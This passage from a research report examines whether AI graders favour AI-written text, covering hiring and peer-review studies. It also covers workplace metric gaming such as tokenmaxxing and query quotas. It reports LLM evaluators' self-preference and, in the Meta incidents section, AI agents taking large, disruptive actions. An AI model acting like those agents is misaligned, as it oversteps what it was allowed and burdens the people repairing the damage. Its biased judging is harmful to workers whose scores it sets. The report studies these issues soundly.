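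The general finding that people adjust to whatever they believe the judge rewards is the most likely to carry over. Warehouse workers and freelancers on rating platforms have adjusted in this way for years. The specific adjustments are less likely to last, because participants mostly acted on assumptions about AI in general, which Goergen and colleagues could change with a short writing exercise. A support agent who gets a score for each of her 400 monthly chats can rely on experience instead, and she will learn what her grader scores highly, whether or not that is what her employer wants.

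## Do AI graders favour work written by AI?

Ana might learn from 400 scores a month that her grader gives more points to the assistant's sentences than to her own. AI models often choose AI-written text over human-written text with the same facts. Differences are much smaller when an AI wrote every text, and polish seems to have little effect on the scores from at least one system. Most of the evidence concerns job applications and research papers, not employees' work.

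### Bias or good judgment?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above comparable work from people or other models. If a model picks its own summaries 80 percent of the time, it may be biased, or its summaries may be better, so researchers need a separate measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the amount by which a model's scores for its own answers exceed independent "gold" judgments.

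The best-known explanation is that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further to change how well they recognised their own work, and self-preference rose and fell with recognition. They note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

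Later work has weakened the case. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging other answers to it, which can look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by taking cases where a model's own answer was worse than a rival's and replacing it with an equally wrong answer from a third model. On one multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62 percent chance of being better than the rival's, but it gave other models' wrong answers about 43 percent, so only 19 of the 62 points could be self-preference.

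This control removed 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries more often than their own. Some self-preference remained in other tests, especially in larger models.

Familiarity may explain part of what remains. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites research in which models gave higher scores to predictable text, whoever wrote it. A model's own wording is predictable to it, and other models' wording may be too, which would lead it to favour AI text in general.

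### AI text against human text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for this general preference. They showed models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by an AI, and asked which item to recommend. The table shows how often models and human research assistants chose the item that GPT-4 had described.

| | Models | People |
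|---|---|---|
| **Products** | 89% | 36% |
| **Research papers** | 78% | 61% |
| **Films** | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only 13 assistants, six for each kind of item. The gap for products is so wide that a few unusual assistants probably can't explain it. The gap for films is less certain, and it disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries.

None of the descriptions had an author's name or label, so a published reply, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), questioned whether the models were responding to AI authorship as such. Żatuchin's re-analysis of the data gives some support to this doubt, at least about models recognising their own work. The same five models served as writers and judges, so a model that favoured its own prose should have chosen it more often than the other four did. On average, a model chose its own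 text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the models' general preferences would predict, which could easily be chance. The re-analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points.

The shared preference was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a business interest in the question, but the calculations use public data. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

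Hiring offers a more practical test, because applicants and employers may use the same models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Each résumé opened with a summary, typically about 50 words long. Several models wrote new summaries based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing anything else about the candidate.

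After adjusting for features such as length, tone and sentence structure, Xu and colleagues found self-preference of 67 to 82 percent in the larger models. These figures are the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one, so a model with a self-preference of 82 percent picks its own 91 percent of the time and the human one 9 percent. Self-preference was much lower in smaller models, at 28 percent for Mistral-7B and about 12 percent for a small version of Llama.

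Measuring length and tone controls for quality only roughly, since a muddled summary can match a clear one on both. Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge which summaries were better. The three models in this check tended to choose their own summaries even when people preferred the human-written ones. This is more convincing evidence of bias, although each person compared only 30 pairs. The preference also persisted, usually in weaker form, when the models only polished the human summary, as many applicants would ask them to do.

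Preferences between models were less consistent. After the statistical adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. With human judgments as the measure of quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

Xu and colleagues simulated how this could affect applicants, using 30 shortlists in each of 24 occupations. For each shortlist, five candidates entered twice, once with their own summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model then chose four of the ten entries. The AI versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture. Some of it may reflect better writing, because the simulation controlled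 for the candidates' qualifications but not for how well the summaries presented them. The simulation also assumed that every applicant who used AI had chosen the same model as the employer.

### When every applicant uses AI

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, compared only AI-written cover letters, with no human-written ones. They chose ten jobs and 50 candidates for each, and had eleven models write a letter for every candidate. Nine of those models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the CV, the letter or both. They scored each case four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

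When the graders saw only the letters, they broadly agreed on which models wrote the best ones. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, while letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.53 below it. Once the graders could also see the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. The order changed too, with GPT-4o-mini falling from a close second to slightly below average. With the CV visible, some models favoured their own letters by up to 0.22 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't.

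Small differences can still matter near a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues had each grader rank the candidates by CV alone, then gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another. Even when the same model wrote everyone's letters, about two of the top 25 dropped out of the top half. The worst pairing, with Llama-3.1-8B writing for the top 25 and DeepSeek V3.2 for the bottom 25, pushed out another 1.8 on average, roughly doubling the number.

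The ranking of writers seems to come from measurable features of the letters. The graders gave the most credit by far to letters whose content closely matched the job advertisement, followed by letters that were easier to read. Once the researchers accounted for a set of such features, knowing which model wrote a letter did almost nothing to help explain its score, so the graders are unlikely to be responding to a hidden signature. How much of the remaining effect to call bias is debatable. A letter that addresses the job is arguably a better letter, and a human recruiter might reward it too, but using a different chatbot doesn't make the candidate better qualified.

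### Nine times out of ten, or a tenth of a point

The results of the two hiring studies are compatible, although the effects look very different in size. Xu and colleagues compared AI text with human text, while every letter in Pagan's study came from an AI. A general preference for AI writing would raise the scores of all those letters, so comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

The studies also differed in their tasks, as Xu's models chose between two summaries while Pagan's graders gave scores. Suppose a grader would give every AI summary 7.1 points and every human summary 7.0. If it has to choose between them, it picks the AI summary every time, a self-preference of 100 percent. If it scores them separately, the difference is only a tenth of a point. Xu's models saw only the two short summaries, whereas Pagan's graders could rely on the CV in the condition with the smallest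 gaps. The studies used different models too, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributes.

A call-centre grader usually scores one conversation at a time, as Pagan's graders scored one candidate at a time. Xu's comparison is still relevant if some agents write their own replies and others send AI drafts. Even a small difference in score could decide whether an agent close to a threshold gets her bonus.

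### Rewriting for the grader

A worker could also finish a piece of work and then ask an AI to make it score better. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 papers submitted to an AI conference. A model rewrote each paper using an AI-written review of it, with no new experiments or human checking. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, for about 25 cents a paper. The new versions used cautious words such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust" more often. Some also added interpretations that the results didn't support.

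One objection is that the papers deserved their higher scores because they had become clearer. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can improve readability, but reply that the scientific content hadn't improved. Their reply is stronger if the score is meant to measure only the science than if it also covers presentation. *Review Arcade* (2026) calls for a study in which people review both the original and the edited versions, which would help settle this. In its own test, superficial automated edits raised the overall AI score for only 36 percent of papers, so rewriting doesn't reliably raise scores.

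*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) controlled more tightly for content. It tested 29 AI-judged measures of peer review quality on 674 reviews by people and 4,044 AI rewrites that preserved what the reviews said. The measures were supposed to assess content, but scores on many of them changed with the wording.

The best contrary evidence comes from a test of students' personal and professional skills. In one question, two friends leading a group project disagree about deadlines, and the student must say how the friends could have worked together better. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) altered 545 answers in various ways and had an LLM-based system rescore them.

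| Version | Average score, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| **Original answer** | 3.11 |
| **Whole answer repeated** | 2.82 |
| **Added sentence restating the scenario** | 3.12 |
| **Added stock phrase about being respectful** | 3.28 |
| **AI rewrite in the simplest language** | 2.89 |
| **AI rewrite in the most complex language** | 3.22 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77 percent longer without improving their scores. Random spelling errors had little effect until they reached about a third of all characters, by which point a person could barely read the text. Padding answers with the stock phrase did raise scores slightly.

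The rewrites are also an indirect test of whether the system favours AI text. GPT-5 mini wrote them at six reading levels, and the system, which is based on related GPT-5 models, scored five of the six sets slightly lower than the students' originals. This evidence is weaker if many students had already used AI. It is also limited because the rewrites were meant to match a reading level, not to score highly.

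The system's design probably helped. Its LLM identifies specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve the disagreement, and a statistical formula based on human ratings turns these into a score. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system on short student answers. Still, their results suggest that AI grading doesn't have to reward polished writing. Customer-service rubrics with categories for tone and readability, like Zendesk's, are designed to reward it.

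### Instructions and mixed panels

Employers can also try to reduce a grader's bias without redesigning it. Xu and colleagues tested two methods. The first was to instruct the grader to focus only on quality and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written a summary. The second was to take a majority vote among the original model and two small Llama models that had shown little self-preference. The table shows self-preference against human text, in percent.

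| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| **Instruction to ignore the source** | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| **Vote with two small models** | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The instruction is easy to add, but how well it works depends heavily on the model. Voting looks better, though part of the improvement could come from added randomness. GPT-4o picks its own summary 91 percent of the time. If two coin tosses replaced the small models on its panel, the panel would pick that summary 70.5 percent of the time, and self-preference would fall from 82 to 41 percent without any better judgment. The real panels reduced it further than that, but an employer should check that a panel still favours good work before relying on it.

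Using one company's model to write and another's to grade should prevent a model from favouring its own work, but it won't remove a preference that the models share. A grader's bias can also depend on the evidence it is given. Pagan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine graders when it was given only letters and the most neutral when it was also given CVs. To choose the least biased grader, an employer would have to test graders on the same kind of evidence it plans to give them.

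### From applications to appraisals

None of these studies tests employee appraisals. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) comes closest to ordinary work, because it had people and an LLM rate teaching assistants' feedback. The human raters thought one assistant's feedback was substantially better than another's, while the LLM rated the two as roughly equal. For another pair, the LLM reversed the human raters' ranking. The teaching assistants wrote all of this feedback themselves, so self-preference can't explain the disagreement, and the comparison can't show whether AI-written feedback would have scored higher.

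Other evidence about an employee should weaken the bias, as the CV did in Pagan's study. But many call-centre scores depend on the transcript alone. If Ana's whole team sends the assistant's drafts, a preference for AI text will raise everyone's score and barely change their ranking. The preference will most disadvantage agents who, like Ana, often replace the assistant's sentences with their own.

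An employer could test for this by taking a sample of replies that agents wrote without AI help, having a model reword them without changing the facts, and running both versions through its grader. Experienced supervisors could then judge the same pairs without knowing which version was which. If the grader gave the reworded replies higher scores but the supervisors saw no improvement, the employer would know roughly how many points replies were gaining from AI style.

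## What happened when firms counted AI use and AI-aided output?

In 2025 and 2026, several companies measured staff who worked with AI by counting things such as tokens or pull requests. These counts don't depend on a grader's taste, so polished writing earns no extra credit. Simple counters produced the figures and people decided what they meant for anyone's job, so these cases are direct evidence about scoring AI-assisted work by numbers but only indirect evidence about AI graders.

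### Tokenmaxxing at Amazon and Meta

Tokenmaxxing means running up AI usage to look productive or meet a usage target. In the spring of 2026, some technology executives encouraged it. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

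Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Some employees said colleagues were giving pointless jobs to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for running AI agents, to raise their token counts. Employees had built one of the leaderboards, KiroRank, themselves. Heavy users could also earn internal badges, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026).

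Secondhand reports about colleagues are weak evidence, but 404 Media found Amazon employees who admitted cheating to climb the ranking. One cheated after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

Amazon told staff that token statistics would not count in their performance evaluations, and it discouraged managers from using them that way. Several employees believed that managers were watching the statistics anyway. Amazon later hid the team-wide statistics from colleagues, but managers could still see them. Employees who don't believe such a promise still have an incentive to raise their numbers, whether or not the numbers affect anyone's rating.

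KiroRank closed on 29 May 2026, and Amazon gave more than one explanation. It announced internally that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that the ranking had raised costs because people were inflating their usage, and added, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon also said that KiroRank had never been an official tool. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also said it tracks tokens to understand cost and efficiency, and discourages using them to measure developers' productivity. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon now measures "normalised deployments", which are meant to show how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

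An engineer at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which covered about 85,000 employees and listed the top 250 AI users, who could earn titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely estimates that the tokens would have cost $900 million at list prices and perhaps over $100 million after discounts. Engineers told him that people near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. Meta took it down in April, shortly after the technology news site The Information reported on it.

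It is less clear how AI use affected appraisals at Meta. One part of the company wanted 65 percent of its engineers to write more than 75 percent of their code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*. A manager in another unit with a similar goal wrote, "We are not tracking this via metrics." Landymore (2026) says in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Meta factored AI usage into performance reviews, but Particle.news' *Meta Accelerates AI Pivot With Training, Coding Targets and New 'Pod' Roles* describes guidance that tied reviews to "AI-driven impact", which differs from usage.

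Meta says that people, not AI, decide ratings and promotions, but that statement doesn't show how much weight they give to employees' AI use. Separately, 26 employees have sued over the alleged role of Meta's AI systems in choosing whom to lay off.

A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about padding their AI use by asking an AI questions that the documentation already answered, having it prototype features nobody planned to build, and using an agent for jobs that were faster by hand. The engineer wanted to avoid standing out as someone who used too little AI, not to top a leaderboard. Another engineer said that people at Salesforce looked up their colleagues' token spending and aimed slightly above the average. These accounts come from a few people at very large companies, so they can't show how common padding was.

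Heavy use can also be a sign of good work. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of the engineer's own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Even if that is accurate, the spending may be a sign of the engineer's skill and not the cause of it. Shopify, an e-commerce company, seems to have avoided much of the padding of AI use by having its head of engineering ask the biggest spenders what they were working on. It also renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

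Within a few months, high bills gave some employees who had worried about using too little AI reason to worry about using too much. Uber used up its 2026 token budget in four months and then limited employees to $1,500 a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also capped staff use.

### A quota of 200 queries

The best evidence on how much AI use is padding comes from a medical-device company in China. Gong and colleagues had the text and time of every query that staff sent to the company's internal AI assistant, so they could check what people asked as well as how often.

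The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees on 1 March 2025. The assistant could find technical documents and customer records, and help a salesperson prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Few people tried it. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of about 2 percent of average monthly pay. A simple counter showed each employee a running total of their queries.

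The quota did bring people to the tool. By the end of March, 14.8 percent of employees had tried it, and this rose to 46 percent by the end of April and 59.1 percent by the end of June. The rule began everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have tried the assistant anyway. But such a sharp rise just after the order was probably not a coincidence. (Around 40 percent of employees had still not tried it by the end of June, which suggests that the threatened fine didn't worry everyone.)

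Many of those who used it were plainly doing just enough to meet the quota. In 12 percent of the monthly records with any usage, the total was exactly 200, and in 95 percent it was no more than 220. Usage was low in the first half of the month and more than doubled in the last few working days. Gong and colleagues classed 31 percent of queries as low-quality because they exactly repeated one that the same person had already sent that month, or were personal or off-task.

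The researchers used an LLM to sort the queries by topic, but only for their own analysis, and its labels did not affect anyone's fine. The labels closely matched human judgments on a sample of 1,000 queries. If the employer had used the LLM to grade employees, they would have had a reason to write filler queries that looked like work.

In July headquarters halved the target from 200 to 100, without examining the queries, after employees complained that 200 took too long. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as only a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 kept the old target through December.

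This confusion was useful for research, because researchers could compare branches that had the new target with branches that still had the old one. In an example with invented numbers, average monthly usage falls from 110 queries to 85 in branches that switch and rises from 100 to 104 in those that don't. Usage in the switching branches drops by 25 queries when it might otherwise have risen by 4, so the estimated effect is a fall of 29. The comparison would be misleading if usage in the switching branches was already following a different trend, but Gong and colleagues found no sign of this in earlier months.

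The actual estimate was also a fall of about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30 percent of the average. About 26 of those, roughly 90 percent of the decline, were repeated or off-task queries. The table compares behaviour under the two targets.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Monthly totals exactly on target** | 12% | 11% |
| **Monthly totals more than 10 percent above target** | 5% | 25% |
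| **Repeated or off-task queries** | 31% | 18% |

People still aimed for the target after it was lowered, since about as many met it exactly as before. But more of them kept using the assistant after reaching the target, presumably because they found it useful.

The 31 percent figure probably understates the padding, because a question about a product the employee already knows well still counts as a new, work-related query, even if she ignores the answer. After the target fell, queries with the highest score for relevance to work rose by 11.5 per employee per month, while total new, work-related queries fell slightly. Less relevant work queries must therefore have dropped by about 14 a month. Some of these were probably padding too, though others may have been real attempts to learn the tool.

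Individual results were available only for the sales staff, who numbered more than 500. Their monthly sales rose by 7 percent after the target fell. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 1 to 14 percent, and the staff came from only eight branches, but the result held when the researchers left out any one branch.

Saved time seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. At two minutes each, making 26 fewer low-quality queries a month saves less than an hour, and making 100 fewer saves a little over three hours, or about 2 percent of a working month. The end-of-month rush may have interfered with closing sales, or people may have used the assistant better once they were under less pressure. Gong and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Their study also doesn't show that the company would have done better without a quota, because it compares a high target with a lower one.

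### Doubling the pull requests

Counting output should work better than counting usage, because an employer has more reason to want finished code than chatbot queries. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that tried this. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public target for staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (those accepted into the project) per engineer within a year. The company provided AI coding tools without token limits, so this was close to a best case.

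The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Little changed when the company announced its target, which it hit in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, then grew as they used it more.

He and colleagues estimate that adopting and using AI raised individual developers' output by about 50%. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, including those who didn't use the tools. Some of it may have come from AI, such as through automated code review, but the data can't show how much. The 50% estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, and busy developers may have had more use for it.

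Developers don't seem to have gamed the pull request target much by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so the extra pull requests weren't mainly routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

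These checks are good evidence against splitting, but weaker evidence that the company got twice as much useful software. AI tools can write long code where short code would do, so larger changes are not necessarily more valuable. Some of the extra bug fixes may also have repaired problems in new AI-written code, but this is less of a worry because developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

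Code review came under the most strain. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by using AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| **With any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **With a written comment from a human reviewer** | 39% | 21% |
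| **With an automated AI review** | 19% | 84% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the target's announcement. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored, so AI tools were mostly checking code that other AI tools had helped to write. This resembles AI grading of AI-assisted work, but the automated reviewers assessed code changes, not developers. The measure of success was still the number of merges, which doesn't show whether a person reviewed the code carefully or approved it without comment.

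Fewer careful reviews could have let more bad code through, but the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) stayed flat or fell slightly. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It can't rule out slower damage, because the share of reverts doesn't reflect unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

The count also excluded the cost of the tools. Spending on Claude Code, the main one, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By April, that was around $19 per pull request, more than ten times the July figure. The extra $17 or so is trivial if the change is useful, but the fact that a change was merged doesn't show that it was useful.

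### More code than finished software

He and colleagues had no records of completed projects, so they couldn't check whether the extra code led to more finished work. Chen and Stratton (2026) could check this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data on 718 firms from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams. The data covered about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and measured output by the tasks and larger projects that engineers completed.

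AI assistants, which suggest code as a person types, had small effects. Agents, which can carry out longer tasks with less supervision, clearly increased the amount of code. Their estimated effects on the number of completed tasks and projects were slightly positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the results rule out an increase in finished output of more than about 12 percent. Chen and Stratton also checked whether individual tasks had become bigger, using a model that predicts how long a task should take, and found no evidence of this.

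Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between coding activity and software releases, which MIT Sloan reported that September in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Internal Meta figures that Reuters obtained show another gap, and they appear in The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

| | Change in coding activity | Change in finished output |
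|---|---|---|
| **Chen and Stratton, firms adopting agents** | Lines of code +30%, pull requests +23% | No significant change in completed tasks or projects |
| **Demirer, Musolff and Yang** | Up to +180% | Releases +30% |
| **Meta, compared with a year earlier** | Code changes +220% | New or upgraded features +36% |

The rows measure different things, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. Meta's figure for code changes covers internal platforms and infrastructure, much of which users would never see as a feature. Still, a 36 percent increase in features is substantial and close to Meta's public claims. In January 2026 its finance chief said output per engineer had risen 30 percent since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). The large number of code changes may therefore have exaggerated a real improvement.

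Major technical and security incidents at Meta also rose by 40 percent from the previous year, and the time spent dealing with them rose by 70 percent. According to an internal post in April, unchecked AI agents had taken large, disruptive actions that people would be unlikely to take. Incidents grew much less than code changes did, so the average change may have become safer. But the people repairing the damage still had more incidents to handle, and the number of incidents grew slightly faster than the number of new features. Meta declined to comment on the figures.

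Other companies have trouble putting a value on extra code. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one interviewee's organisation had gone from about 4 million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase in the annual rate. The interviewee knew of no way to translate those lines into money, and thought the count was useful as a warning sign, "like a canary in a coal mine", but not for managing anyone's performance.

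Lines of generated code are a particularly poor measure because people throw so many of them away. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 coding-agent sessions in which only 44 percent of the code the agents produced ended up in the changes users saved. Asking developers how much AI helps is also unreliable. He et al. point to early studies of code-completion tools in which developers liked the tools even though the measured effects were modest or absent.

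### Gaming, bottlenecks or delay?

Counts of AI use or AI-aided output can rise much faster than value because employees game them, because the extra work gets stuck at a later stage, or because the benefits take time to arrive. An employer needs to know which, because hiring more reviewers can relieve a backlog but won't stop employees from making pointless queries to meet a target.

Gaming best explains the medical-device company's figures. When the pressure eased, most of the queries that disappeared were useless, and sales did not suffer. The admissions from Amazon and Microsoft employees also suggest gaming, but its scale there is less certain.

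Gaming explains much less of the gap between code and finished software. Chen and Stratton followed firms that adopted AI tools, not firms that set targets, so their result doesn't depend on developers trying to meet a target, though some of the firms may have had them. Extra code isn't usually junk, either. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined coding agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects and found that they showed warning signs of security problems no more often than human ones did, and needed no more follow-up work per line. However, contributors may have given the agents easy, well-defined jobs, and results differed considerably between agents.

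The evidence for bottlenecks is stronger in software. Suppose developers write 100 changes a week and reviewers can check 110. If AI raises the number written to 150, the count of submitted changes goes up by half, but 40 changes join the review queue every week. If reviewers respond by approving changes without reading them, the queue disappears and the count of merged changes also rises by half, which would look excellent even though nobody had properly checked many of them.

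Studies have found both responses. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The company that He and colleagues studied relied more on automated checks and silent approvals. Its AI-authored changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge but did not go through more rounds of revision.

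Some companies have responded by changing how they check code. Spotify reviewed its controls and changed how it tests software and reverses faulty updates after its monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). After a series of outages, Amazon told junior and mid-level engineers to have more senior colleagues approve AI-assisted changes, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Pragmatic Engineer. The approval rule may well prevent mistakes, but it gives senior engineers even more to review.

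Delay is harder to test, because a disappointing result may only mean that it's too early to tell. It has some support from Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives and attributed the weak link between AI and measured productivity mainly to a lag before revenue arrives. In another study, He and colleagues compare their results with what happened when companies bought computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which paid off only after firms had reorganised work and people had learned new skills. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, so they can't show what firms gained from agents after that.

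Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more testable prediction in July 2026. He told staff that AI agents had not developed as quickly as he had expected, but that he still expected benefits within three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027.

A delay in the benefits of practice doesn't explain the medical-device company's results well. Employees in branches that kept the 200-query target practiced more with the assistant, so if forced practice takes a few months to improve sales, those branches should eventually have caught up or pulled ahead. Instead, the branches with the lower target kept their sales advantage through the end of the study period in December 2025. That might have changed later, but employees probably don't learn much by repeating the same question at the end of the month.

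Some extra output may also be honest, finished work that people don't want. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's data, downloads did not rise in line with software releases. Review can't have held downloads back, because the releases had already got past any reviewers. Vincent Gusdorf, who leads AI analysis at the credit-rating agency Moody's, told O'Brien, "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI." A firm that counted releases would rate a developer who released a third app that nobody downloads above a colleague who spent the month improving one that people use.

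## Which feedback loops follow, and which have been observed?

The medical-device company's quota led employees to pad their AI queries. They complained about the time this took, and within about four months headquarters had halved the quota. This is a complete feedback loop, a cycle in which scores change behaviour and the changed behaviour alters later scores, tools or targets. The loop was also self-correcting, as was the one at Amazon, which shut down its token ranking after padded usage had raised its costs.

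Other loops could grow stronger each time they repeat. In the table, a loop is "observed" if researchers or reporters have documented every step in one workplace, "partly observed" if they have documented only some of the steps, and "inferred" if its main links are based on reasoning.

| | Steps | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Usage targets** | Employer counts AI use → employees pad it → costs or complaints grow → employer lowers or drops the target | Observed |
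| **Preferred style** | Grader gives AI-style work extra points → its users win more bonuses → colleagues copy them | Partly observed |
| **Volume** | AI tools increase output → people can't check it all → employer automates the checking → quick checks attract more output | Partly observed |
| **Recorded work** | Employer records work → the records train new tools or graders → workers adapt to them → later records change | Partly observed |
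| **Rising targets** | AI tools raise output → employer raises targets → workers rely more on the tools → output rises again | Inferred |

### Copying the winners

A simple model shows why a writing style that a grader favors could spread through a team. The true quality of work across a large team follows a normal distribution. The grader measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 0.5 standard deviations to the score of any work written in an AI style. Workers with the top 30 percent of scores receive a bonus.

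Before anyone uses the style, a worker needs to be 0.52 standard deviations above average to win. The first worker to adopt it needs to be only 0.02 standard deviations above average, which 49 percent of people are. As more workers adopt it, the cut-off rises.

| Workers using AI style | Cut-off score | A user's chance of a bonus | A non-user's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 0.52 | 49% | 30% |
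| **Half the team** | 0.79 | 39% | 21% |
| **All but one** | 1.02 | 30% | 15% |

Adopting the style improves a worker's chance whatever everyone else does, and the advantage shrinks only from 19 percentage points to 15 as others adopt it. If everyone adopts it, they all have the same 30 percent chance they started with. If one worker holds out, her chance falls to half of what it was, although her work hasn't changed.

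The employer loses little. At half adoption, the winners' average true quality falls from 1.16 to 1.12 standard deviations above the mean, and at full adoption the ranking is the same as at the start. The loop mainly harms people who are slow to join it, and wastes the time the team spends on restyling. The employer pays more if the bonus has a fixed threshold, like Ana's 80 percent. If the cut-off stayed at 0.52, full adoption would raise the share of winners from 30 to 49 percent and the cost of bonuses by nearly two thirds. The employer would then have a reason to raise the threshold.

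The grader's preference for the AI style could also grow stronger. When half the team uses the style, about 64 percent of the winners use it. If the employer then gave the grader the winners' work as examples of good work, the style would be more common in those examples than in the team's work as a whole.

There is evidence for the separate steps of the loop. AI models often choose AI-written text over human text, and Goergen and colleagues found that people change how they present themselves to suit what they think an AI wants. But those experiments didn't test whether a style spreads from bonus winners to their colleagues, so the full loop remains a prediction. The size of the premium is also an assumption. If it were 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.5, the first adopter's chance of a bonus would be about 34 percent, and colleagues might never notice the advantage.

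### Does quick review attract more work?

The first steps of the volume loop are well documented. At the software company that set out to double its pull requests, automated review overtook human review within months. The same steps have appeared in academic publishing. A 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 papers, and its AI system produced reviews within a day.

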